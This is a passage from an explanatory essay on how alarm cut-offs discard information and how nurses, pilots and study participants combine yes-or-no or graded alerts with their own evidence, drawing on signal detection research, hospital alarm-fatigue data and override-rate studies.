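so the alert provides about 0.11 bits. With the full score, the probability of danger is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the distance above the midpoint in standard deviations. A score just above the midpoint, at x = 0.1, gives 52%, and a score of x = 2 gives 88%. The average remaining uncertainty over all scores is 0.84 bits, so the score provides about 0.16 bits and the cut-off keeps about two-thirds of that. In the example ward there is much less uncertainty to begin with, because only 2% of patients are ill. The score provides about 0.056 bits and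 the alert 0.038, which is again about two-thirds.

A similar fraction appears when researchers split a measurement at its median to compare the high and low groups, as they often do. Cohen (1983) calculated the loss in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, and MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues give the derivation in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. If p and q are the shares of people on either side of the split and h is the height of the bell curve there, the split multiplies the measurement's correlation with an outcome by h ÷ √(pq). At the median this is 0.399 ÷ 0.5, or 0.798. Its square is 2/π, or about 0.64, so the split keeps 64% of the variation that the measurement could explain. A study of 50 people becomes roughly as informative as a study of 32.

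More information is lost when the split is further from the median, and a split with 10% of people above it keeps about 34% of the information. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2005), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, write that when researchers split a variable they are adjusting for, part of its influence stays in the results. Using more groups reduces the loss, and Altman and Royston say it can be quite small with four or five groups.

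The 2/π figure describes how well researchers can estimate a relationship from many cases, not how well a nurse can decide about one patient. If she has two options, the harm from each kind of mistake is fixed, and she has no other evidence, an alert with a cut-off at t serves her as well as the full score. The formula also assumes that the measurement has a bell-shaped distribution and that the outcome rises with it in a straight line. In the example ward, the risk is close to zero over most of the range and rises steeply at the top, so the alert correlates slightly better with illness (0.31) than the raw score does (0.28).

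The same fraction appears in communications engineering, where a receiver that records only whether a weak signal is above or below the midpoint has 2/π of the capacity of one that records its exact strength (*Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better at Low SNR*, 2011). *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better* (2012) shows that an off-centre cut-off can avoid this loss in the limit of very weak signals, but only if the sender transmits in rare, strong bursts. By analogy, a high alert threshold should discard little information when danger is rare but obvious.

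### Readings that hover near the limit

A bedside monitor repeatedly compares a patient's readings with a limit. If the limit for blood oxygen is 90% and a patient drifts between 89% and 91%, the alarm can sound dozens of times although her condition has hardly changed. If a reading fluctuates smoothly and its values follow a bell curve, it crosses the limit at a rate proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the patient's average to the limit in standard deviations. A patient whose average is two standard deviations from the limit sets off about 14% as many alarms as one whose average is at the limit, and a patient three standard deviations away sets off about 1% as many.

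Monitors often delay an alarm to give the reading time to recover. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used recordings from 3,430 patients to estimate how many low-oxygen alarms each patient would set off per day.

| Oxygen limit | 20-second delay | 30-second delay | 40-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 85% | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 89% | 28.8 | 22.8 | 17.5 |

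Increasing the alarm delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes between a third and nearly half of the alarms. Raising the low-oxygen limit from 85% to 89% has an even larger effect, multiplying the number of alarms by about six, because most patients' readings are in the mid-90s, closer to the higher limit.

Adding a delay before an alarm sounds also makes every true alarm later. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that waiting a further ten seconds could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-pulse alarms, but the recordings could not show which patients would have gone on to get worse. Ten seconds hardly matter for a patient who may develop sepsis in four hours, but they would be 40% of the time a pilot has if a collision is possible in 25 seconds.

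A delay can also depend on the score. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a setting on Philips monitors that uses both how far a reading is past the limit and how long it has been there. This keeps some of the information that a plain cut-off discards, such as the greater urgency of a reading of 70% than one of 89%.

### Many limits at once

A patient on a monitor usually has several limits, and each one can produce false alarms. If each of n limits has a false-alarm rate of f and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them gives a false alarm is

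1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If ten limits each give a false alarm 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Four such limits lower the combined specificity from 99% to 96%, a drop that Romero-Brufau and colleagues found would halve the positive predictive value at a base rate of 2%. With ten limits and the same sensitivity of 99%, the predictive value would fall from about 66% to 17%. In practice the errors overlap, because a patient who moves can disturb several sensors at once, so the combined false-alarm rate is usually lower than the formula gives.

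The formula also applies to repeated checks of one score. The Epic model scores each patient 96 times a day, and if each score had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 62% of healthy patients would set off at least one alert a day. Successive scores are far from independent, so the real figure would be much lower, but even a small false-alarm rate per score can add up to many false alarms over a day.

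Separate limits also discard information before anyone can combine it. A patient with five readings just inside their limits may be in more danger than one with a single reading just outside, but only the second sets off an alarm. Suppose ten vital signs each have a d′ of 1 and are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones. If each sign had its own limit with a 1% false-alarm rate, at least one alarm would sound for 62% of ill patients and 9.6% of healthy ones. A single limit on the sum of the ten readings, set to give the same 9.6% false-alarm rate, would catch 97% of ill patients. Real vital signs are correlated, so the advantage would be smaller.

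*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found that, in surgical patients with wireless sensors, an hourly combined score produced fewer alarms than hourly limits on individual vital signs. Wynants and colleagues likewise advise against splitting a model's input measurements into categories, and recommend basing any necessary risk groups on the risk the model calculates.

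## How people combine an alert with their own evidence

A nurse has often seen the patient and formed an impression by the time a sepsis advisory appears. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the alarm and the person, in places such as cockpits and power-plant control rooms, as two detectors working in sequence. The alarm applies its cut-off first, then the person looks at evidence that partly overlaps with the alarm's and makes the decision. Meyer and Kuchar used the same kind of model to work out how much an alert can help and when it does harm.

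### Two criteria instead of one

A person working alone has one criterion. With an alarm she should have two, a lower one after an alert, which is already some evidence of danger, and a higher one when there is no alert. Suppose she would act on her own evidence at a likelihood ratio of L. With the alarm, the ratio she should require becomes

after an alert: L × (alarm's false-alarm rate ÷ alarm's hit rate)

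with no alert: L × (1 − alarm's false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − alarm's hit rate).

In the example ward, where a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless check and 2% of patients are ill, L is about 2.6. The alert is eight times as common among ill patients as among well ones, so an alert lowers the threshold for the nurse's own evidence to 0.3. She should then check the patient unless her impression is at least three times as typical of a well patient as of an ill one. Without an alert, she should check only if her impression is at least about 12 times as typical of an ill patient as of a well one.

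Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, half of the cases are dangerous, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. They put the average harmless case at −0.5 on the scale of evidence and the average dangerous case at 0.5. Working alone, the person should call a case dangerous when the evidence is above −0.693. The aid raises an alert when its evidence is above −0.3, which flags 79% of dangerous cases and 42% of harmless ones. The person should lower their own threshold to −1.321 after an alert and raise it to 0.313 when there is no alert.

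If she follows this rule, she catches 88% of the dangerous cases, as she did alone, but her false-alarm rate falls from 58% to 45%. Her d′ with the aid is 1.30.

The right distance between the two criteria, on a logarithmic scale of likelihood ratios, depends only on the quality of the aid. A skilled nurse and a novice using the same aid should therefore adjust the likelihood ratio they require by the same factor, and so should people who disagree about how bad a miss is.

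### How much an alert can add

If both sources are graded and independent, and the person weighs them ideally, their combined d′ is

√(d′H² + d′A²),

where H stands for the human and A for the aid. A yes-or-no aid gives her less to work with. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result for many pairs, adjusting the aid's cut-off each time to suit the pair, and found that this formula fits closely:

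√(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A).

The last column of this table has their calculated values, which differ slightly from the fitted formula.

| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best with the full score | Best with a yes-or-no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 |

The pair gains most when its members are about equally good. A person with a d′ of 1 adds almost nothing to an aid with a d′ of 2, which would score 2.00 without her. (The fitted formula fails for very weak aids. Below about 0.3 of the person's d′, it puts the pair below the person alone, which can't happen if she uses the aid ideally.)

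An alarm's best cut-off usually changes when a person combines its alerts with their own evidence. Sorkin and Woods observed that designers normally choose the cut-off that is best for the alarm alone. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the best cut-off for an aid working alone is −0.693, but the expected cost for the aid and person together is lowest with a cut-off near −0.25, so the aid should raise fewer alerts when a person uses it. In this example, the change reduces the expected cost by only about 1%. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains when designers also take the operator's workload into account.

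*A Distributed Signal Detection Theory Model* (Lehto and Papastavrou, 1991) applied similar reasoning to product warnings, and *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) tested it on ten drivers. The drivers earned money for safe overtaking decisions in a simulator, which warned them when the gap was probably too small. With the cut-off that suits an alarm working alone, the system missed no dangerous gaps but gave frequent false alarms. Four drivers sometimes ignored the warning and made risky attempts to pass, although the group still did better than with no warnings. With the cut-off calculated for the driver and alarm together, the system missed some dangerous gaps but gave no false alarms, and the drivers did better than with the first cut-off.

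### When the person and the alarm share evidence

Meyer and Kuchar list six assumptions. Five are that the operator and the organisation want the same thing; that the costs of errors do not depend on whether there was an alert; that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, which an alert does not change; that events are independent over time; and that every decision is yes or no. The sixth, which matters most, is that the person's evidence is uncorrelated with the aid's among dangerous cases, and also among safe ones.

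In a hospital, the alert and the clinician's evidence are rarely independent. The sepsis software and the nurse both use the patient's temperature and pulse, so a misleading pulse will distort both the alert and the nurse's judgement. For two graded sources with the same d′ and a correlation of r, the best combined d′ is d′ × √(2 ÷ (1 + r)). If each source has a d′ of 1, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the best combined d′ from 1.41 to 1.15. If the correlation is 1, the second source adds nothing.

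*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) shows the same pattern in image-recognition tasks. Pairing a person with a machine produced an average gain of 4.2% when the correlation between their errors was below a calculated limit. Above the limit, the gain was 0.3%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Shared evidence can also worsen a person's judgement if she counts it twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who treats an AI system's output as independent of her own evidence. Suppose she has a d′ of 1, the system has a d′ of 0.45, and she already knows four-fifths of what the system's output is based on. By the paper's formula, using the output this way lowers her d′ to about 0.97. The loss is small, but even perfect use of the system would raise her d′ by less than 0.01.

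A hospital that wants its alerts to help nurses should therefore base them on evidence the nurses lack. A slow trend across three days of laboratory results might help them more than a more accurate reading of the pulse they have just taken.

### Too much trust and too little

Meyer and Kuchar's second result concerns people who adjust their criteria too much or too little. The pair performs only as well as the person alone if she ignores the aid, and only as well as the aid alone if she always obeys it. It outperforms both the person and the aid only when her adjustment falls within a limited range between these extremes. The table shows what their model implies for a person with a d′ of 2, using either a weak aid or a strong one with its cut-off midway between the two averages.

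| How far the person adjusts her criteria | Pair's d′ with a weak aid (d′ 1) | Pair's d′ with a strong aid (d′ 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A quarter of the ideal amount | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| The ideal amount | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Three times the ideal amount | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Always obeys the aid | 1.0 | 3.0 |

She performs worse with the weak aid than she did alone because she trusts it too much. The strong aid improves her performance, but she trusts it too little, so together they do worse than the aid would on its own. An evaluation that compared only aided with unaided staff would count this second case as a success.

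*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats taking advice as a detection task in its own right, in which a person has to tell correct advice from incorrect. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and the aid is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the aid is right in 18 of those. She scores 80% if she always keeps her own answer and 90% if she always accepts the aid's. To beat the aid, she has to accept its advice selectively. If she accepts it in 80% of the disagreements where the aid is right and only 30% of those where it is wrong, she scores 92%.

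Experiments suggest that people are not very good at combining an alert with their own evidence. In the earliest of the aided experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people listened for a faint sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. They changed their criterion for reporting the sound in the right direction, but not far enough. Later experiments with simulated production and fault-finding tasks had the same result. In one of these, people searched for a longer line among sixteen, and a cue helped only if it also showed where to look.

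People also respond to uninformative cues. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), some participants had a warning light that was unrelated to the state of the system. They were still responding to it at the end of the experiment, and found it especially hard to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging. If people tend to treat every aid as moderately good, that could explain both why they give useless aids too much weight and why they give good ones too little.

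*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) provides the clearest measurements of under-trust. Across three experiments, about 110 people judged whether an image of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its assessment first, and participants were told that it was right 93% of the time.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
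|---|---|---|
| People alone | 82–83% | 13–14% |
| People with the aid | 89–90% | 8–10% |
| Aid alone | 93% | 7% |

The aid helped, but people would have done better by copying it. They moved their criteria only about half as far as they should have, and they did no better when the aid also showed how strong its evidence was. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, the same researchers found that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved people's discrimination, but one that was 60% reliable did not. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found in an experiment with 127 people that they fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an aid could help most.

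Kong and colleagues found a similar result when 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the model's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. People using GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, were less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

Experienced nurses might discount an aid even more than students sorting coloured dots did, because the students had little reason to think they knew better than the aid. But nurses, unlike the students, often have information that the software lacks, so some of what looks like under-trust on a ward may be good judgement.

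Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in how much evidence people require before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two designs of AI assistance and found similar overall accuracy, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to agree that they had found a match.

An alert may also change discrimination. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people seemed to work on different ROC curves with and without an alert, probably because the alert made them look more carefully. In one condition of the early listening experiment, a very reliable cue instead led people to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound was still the better evidence. Both findings conflict with the assumption that an alert leaves the person's own evidence unchanged. They concern attention during the task and are not evidence of a lasting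 loss of skill.

### Frequent false alarms

*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) studied how quickly people respond to alarms that are often false. Participants earned bonuses for keeping up a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings, so every response to a false warning cost them something. Participants responded quickly when the warnings' positive predictive value was high. At middling to low values, their response times split into a fast group and a slow group, and at low values most were slow.

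Getty and colleagues concluded that the responses were close to the best possible for the bonuses and penalties on offer. The same arithmetic applies to a nurse. In the example ward, 14% of alerts are true, so dropping everything to answer one is worthwhile only if delay in a true case does at least six times as much harm as a needless interruption.

An alarm affects people in two ways, which Meyer named compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is taking its silence to mean that all is well. In terms of the model, compliance is how far the criterion falls after an alert and reliance is how far it rises without one. False alarms mostly weaken the case for compliance, and misses mostly weaken the case for reliance, as the formulas for the two criteria show:

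| Alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate | An alert multiplies the odds of danger by | No alert divides the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | 8 | 4.5 |
| 80% and 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 9 |

Doubling the false-alarm rate halves the value of an alert as evidence but barely changes the value of silence. If the miss rate is halved instead, silence becomes twice as strong as evidence and an alert only slightly stronger. A low cut-off, which gives many false alarms and few misses, should therefore make operators slow to answer the alarm but relaxed while it is quiet.

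In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots keep a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that would pass within three miles. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss, rather than one, the pilots complied with it less but tracked the target better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because the consequences of a miss are so serious.

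That conclusion probably does not extend to hospital wards. More than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting path, so 72% of the alerts were true even in the version with many false alarms. A ward nurse whose alerts are true 14% of the time has much less reason to comply with them. Results also differ on whether false alarms do more damage than misses. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* tested people on simulated baggage screening with an aid that was right 95% of the time, and found no sign that false alarms did more damage.

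### Alarm counts and override rates in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to become less responsive to alarms after hearing too many. Published alarm counts are large but vary widely. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version* (2026), on a questionnaire about alarm fatigue, cites 100 to 400 alarms per intensive-care bed per day. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites about 820 per patient, and as many as 1,503.

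Some of the variation arises because people count different things. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the American government's patient-safety website, PSNet, describes a 2014 study that recorded more than two million alerts in a month across 66 intensive-care beds. The primer gives the rate as 187 alerts per patient per day. Two million alerts would be about 1,000 per bed per day, so the 187 must cover only some of them, probably those that made a sound.

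The most familiar estimate is that 85% to 99% of alarms are clinically insignificant. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) attributes this figure to a 2013 warning from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. However, *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites research in which 71% of alarms were valid and only 15% were false. Both figures can be right if "valid" means that the reading really crossed the limit. For example, a patient's oxygen saturation may fall below a 90% limit and recover within seconds. The alarm is then valid but clinically insignificant, which in aviation would be called a nuisance alert.

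In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish emergency departments and measured how staff responded. An alarm sounded on average every 30 seconds at the two busier sites and every two minutes at the rural one. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, but the median for low-severity alarms was 132 seconds.

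Staff responded more slowly when there were more alarms, especially to low-severity ones. For severe alarms, an extra 128 alarms an hour, which would roughly double the rate at the busier sites, was associated with a one-second delay. For low-severity alarms, fewer than five extra alarms an hour were associated with the same delay, so doubling the rate would add about 25 seconds if the trend held. The delay is not necessarily due to fatigue, because staff also have less time in busy hours, and confirming an alarm may only mean pressing a button. But staff answered severe alarms twelve times as fast as minor ones, which they would not have done if they had stopped listening.

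Studies of pop-up warnings in electronic records usually report an override rate, the share of warnings that the doctor dismisses. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) states that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%.

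More specific alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. The rate did not clearly rise over the five years, as it might have if doctors were growing tired of the alert.

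### When ignoring an alert is rational

A nurse should ignore an alert when the probability of danger, given both the alert and her own evidence, is below t, the threshold at which a check becomes worthwhile. If 14% of alerts are true and a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless check, she needs fairly strong evidence that the patient is well to ignore an alert. If only 3% are true, she should ignore the alert unless she has her own reason for concern.

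A person with no evidence of her own should answer either every alert of a given kind or none. Bartlett and McCarley cite experiments in which people who cannot see the raw data instead respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are true and, as before, missing a true alert is as bad as making 19 needless checks. Answering every alert leads to 900 needless checks, while answering none is as bad as making 1,900. Answering a random 10% is as bad as making 1,800, which is only slightly better than ignoring them all.

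A doctor with her own evidence can choose which alerts to accept, so a high override rate may be right. For example, two doctors might each override 900 of those 1,000 alerts. One accepts 80 true alerts and 20 false ones, while the other accepts 10 true and 90 false. Their override rates are identical, but the first is distinguishing true alerts from false ones very well and the second is doing no better than chance.

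The painkiller study provides some evidence that doctors override alerts selectively. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a previous prescription for this type of drug, but only 4% of the alerts for everyone else. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before was at less risk, and the alert did not take that earlier tolerance into account. Some may also have been renewing prescriptions out of habit, and override rates cannot separate the two explanations.

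Doctors who override an alert may still take the danger seriously. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 60% of the time, and in 88% of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

Doctors are right to ignore some other alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that prompted doctors to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished the step that had to come first. Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced in 2024 that its researchers could predict from patients' characteristics which alerts staff would dismiss. For example, doctors tended to reject reminders about breast cancer screening for patients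 in hospice care. The researchers identified 96 changes to the alert rules that matched later corrections or accepted practice, which together would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts.

Selective dismissal becomes dangerous when it turns into a habit of ignoring every alert. PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", which was probably sound advice for most of the alerts that doctor saw.

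Hospitals could reduce the temptation by removing the worst alerts, but developers have different incentives from the people who answer the alerts. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary which found that developers were reluctant to remove alerts because they feared liability if a patient was harmed without a warning. This violates Meyer and Kuchar's first assumption, that everyone loses the same amount from a given error. A developer who risks a lawsuit over a missing alert, and loses nothing when a nurse answers a false one, will choose a lower cut-off than the one at which the nurse and the alarm perform best together.

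## Graded alarms and rules that refer uncertain cases to a person

A hospital can give an alarm two or more cut-offs instead of one, so that it has several levels, each showing nurses roughly how likely the danger is. Extra cut-offs can also divide the work, so that software handles the clear cases and a person decides the uncertain ones.

### What extra levels add

A graded alarm with four levels, counting silence as one of them, needs three cut-offs. The three cut-offs from the earlier ward example would sort 1,000 patients like this:

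| Level | Ill | Not ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 20 | 35% |
| Medium | 5 | 78 | 6% |
| Low | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Silence | 2 | 784 | 0.3% |

The original yes-or-no alert covered the top two rows, and 14% of those alerts were true. A nurse who saw only that alert couldn't know whether her patient's chance of being ill was nearer 35% or 6%. The four levels raise the AUC from 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the full score, so they recover nearly two-thirds of the AUC lost by using a single cut-off. Like the full score, the levels help the nurse mainly when she lacks the time to check every flagged patient or has evidence of her own.

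Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants' main job was a tracking task, but they also had to judge whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal". A monitoring system used coloured lights or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to the demands on it.

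### Experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Most of the later evidence comes from a group in Berlin. Their participants order chemicals by subtracting one three-digit number from another, while an automatic control system checks about six containers of finished product a minute. When the system flags a container, the participant has five seconds to decide whether to repair it.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a yes-or-no alarm with a graded, three-level one. Both had the same lowest cut-off, but the graded alarm divided the alerts into red alarms and yellow warnings. People trusted the graded alarm more and did better at both tasks with it. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) gives the response rates from that experiment. People answered about 70% of the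 yes-or-no alerts, of which 43% were true. With the graded alarm, they answered 99% of the red alarms (88% true) and 31% of the yellow warnings (29% true). They ignored more alerts in total with the graded alarm, but most of those were false.

The same group then added a four-level alarm and divided 44 students among the three systems. Each student saw 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. All three systems had a d′ of 1.7 and the same lowest cut-off, and each gave 68 alerts.

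| Alarm | Signal | Alerts | Share true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-level alarm and the most with the yes-or-no alarm. The graded alarms reduced needless repairs, but misses, which would usually be the more serious error, did not differ significantly. The graded alarms also did not improve performance on the ordering task.

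It is surprising that the fourth level helped. The students could not inspect the containers and lost two points for either kind of mistake, so the best policy was to repair a container only if more than half of the alerts at its level were true. With the yes-or-no alarm, this policy meant ignoring every alert and making 30 mistakes. With three levels, it meant answering only the red alarms and making about 18 mistakes. With four levels, the best possible result was still about 18, because half of the amber alerts were true and answering them made no difference to the total.

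If the students chose at random within each level, their response rates mean they would have made about 36 mistakes with the yes-or-no alarm, 23 with three levels and 19 with four. The fourth level gave them no information that could improve on the best three-level policy, but it brought them closer to that policy. They ignored nearly all the yellow warnings when there were four levels, whereas they had wasted effort on a few of them when there were three.

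Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that the students might have treated yellow like green and amber like red, which would have turned the four-level alarm back into a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter cut-off. In that case, a yes-or-no alarm with that cut-off should work equally well.

### A stricter cut-off instead of more levels

In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested that possibility by comparing three-level and four-level alarms with two yes-or-no alarms, one with a low cut-off and one with a stricter one. Participants again worked on a second task at the same time. The researchers measured joint performance, meaning the final decisions of the person and alarm together.

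Only the four-level alarm and the stricter yes-or-no alarm improved joint discrimination over the low cut-off. The stricter alarm also led to the fewest joint misses of the four systems. An alarm with a stricter cut-off misses more dangerous cases by itself, so the people using it must have more than made up for this by answering a larger share of its alerts.

A stricter alarm could have led the 44 students to repair more faulty containers. The low cut-off flagged 29 of the 30 faulty containers, but students answered only 56% of the alerts, so they would have repaired about 16. A yes-or-no alarm at the four-level system's middle cut-off would give 34 alerts and flag only 23 of the faulty containers, but people would repair more of them than with the low cut-off if they answered more than 70% of the alerts. That seems achievable, because 68% of the stricter alarm's alerts would be true, and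 students answered two-thirds of the amber alerts even though only half of those were true.

The most serious challenge to the case for graded alarms is that many of the earlier experiments compared them with a yes-or-no alarm that had a low cut-off and gave many false alarms. Some of the benefit attributed to the extra levels may therefore have come from having a stricter cut-off available. A designer who can't add levels, or doesn't want to train staff to use them, might get most of the same improvement by raising the cut-off.

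A stricter alarm reduces joint misses only if people were ignoring a good share of the alerts before. If pilots follow nearly every alert, raising the cut-off will add misses. In the example ward, the higher cut-off flags 11 ill patients instead of 16, so nurses would have to respond to its alerts about one and a half times as often to find as many. They might, since 35% of the alerts would be true instead of 14%, but the Berlin experiments can't show whether they would, because faults were common in the simulated plant and ignoring one cost a student a few cents.

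### Why the experiments disagree

Zirk and colleagues found no improvement in joint discrimination with a three-level alarm, although earlier experiments had found that three levels helped. Three levels may have been too few, because a single yellow warning that is true 29% of the time covers some cases worth acting on and many that are not. But Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey varied the proportions of the different alerts in a graded alarm and found no effect on performance (*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*). The position of the cut-offs may therefore matter less than this explanation suggests.

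Performance also depends on whether people can check the raw data. When Wiczorek and Manzey let participants check alerts against the underlying data, they made better decisions about alerts with both kinds of alarm. People with the yes-or-no alarm did worse on the other task as a result, but people with the graded alarm did not. The best results came from people who had the graded alarm and could check the data. However, when Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more demanding, the advantage of the graded alarm disappeared. Perhaps a graded alarm helps mainly by showing people which alerts to check, which is of little use if they can seldom do so.

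A heavy workload should make that guidance more valuable. In Bustamante's *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload and Likelihood* (2005), 30 students did tracking, fuel-management and monitoring tasks. Those with the graded alarm had a higher d′ when responding to alerts and answered more of the true alarms at every level of workload. Wiczorek and colleagues reviewed the early experiments and thought the benefit was greatest when people were busy and the alarm gave many false alerts.

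The share of true alerts made a large difference in Clark and Bustamante's (2008) experiment, *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*. Forty students flew a simulated round trip while deciding whether to answer engine alarms. Engine malfunctions were rare (10%) for half of the students and very common (90%) for the other half. Someone who answers every alarm scores 0.5 on the accuracy measure, because they answer all the false alarms as well as all the true ones.

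| Chance of a malfunction | Accuracy with a yes-or-no alarm | Accuracy with a graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When malfunctions were common, nearly every alarm deserved an answer, and the students answered essentially all of them, so the extra levels changed nothing. When malfunctions were rare, students with the two kinds of alarm were about equally willing to respond on average, but those with the yes-or-no alarm differed far more from one another. This suggests that some of them answered most alarms and others very few.

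Extra levels may even do harm when the alarm is very accurate. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) reports an experiment in which people searched X-ray images of baggage with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. With yes-or-no advice, their d′ rose steadily with the aid's reliability. With four-level advice, it rose between 70% and 80% but fell at 90%. The researchers attribute this fall to the effort of interpreting graded messages.

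Only 18 of the 21 participants provided usable data, and each reliability level had a different group of six people. Each person used both yes-or-no and graded advice, so the comparison between the two kinds of advice is fairer than the comparison between reliability levels. The fall at 90% could easily reflect who happened to be in that group. It justifies a larger experiment, but it is too weak to support the researchers' suggestion of changing the type of alarm according to its estimated reliability.

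A designer can also keep a yes-or-no alarm and tell users how far to trust it. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared ways of doing this with sixty participants at the University of Michigan. Participants kept a drifting circle on a target while a detector warned of people in photographs from drones. They could switch screens to check the photographs, but had to stop tracking the circle to do so. One group saw how often the detector was right overall, another saw how often it was right when it gave an alert and when it was silent, and a third saw its hit rate and its correct-rejection rate.

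For the less reliable detector, these figures were:

| Information shown | Values | How often people trusted silence without checking | Average score for both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 10.6 |
| Share of alerts and silences that were right | 54% and 92% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 38% | 9.9 |

People who saw the hit rate and correct-rejection rate had the lowest total scores. To use those figures, they needed to combine them with the base rate, which they were not given. Detection accuracy was similar in all three groups. The differences in total score came from the tracking task, because people who trusted that no alarm meant no problem spent less time switching screens.

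The Michigan experiment showed that the kind of probability matters, and an alarm level that people learn to read as "usually true" tells them something close to what the second group was told. But the experiment did not include a graded alarm, so it can't show that extra levels help. Even the right kind of information sometimes fails to help. Du and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues in which rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely a target was, but people became no better at telling targets from noise.

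### Two cut-offs with a person in between

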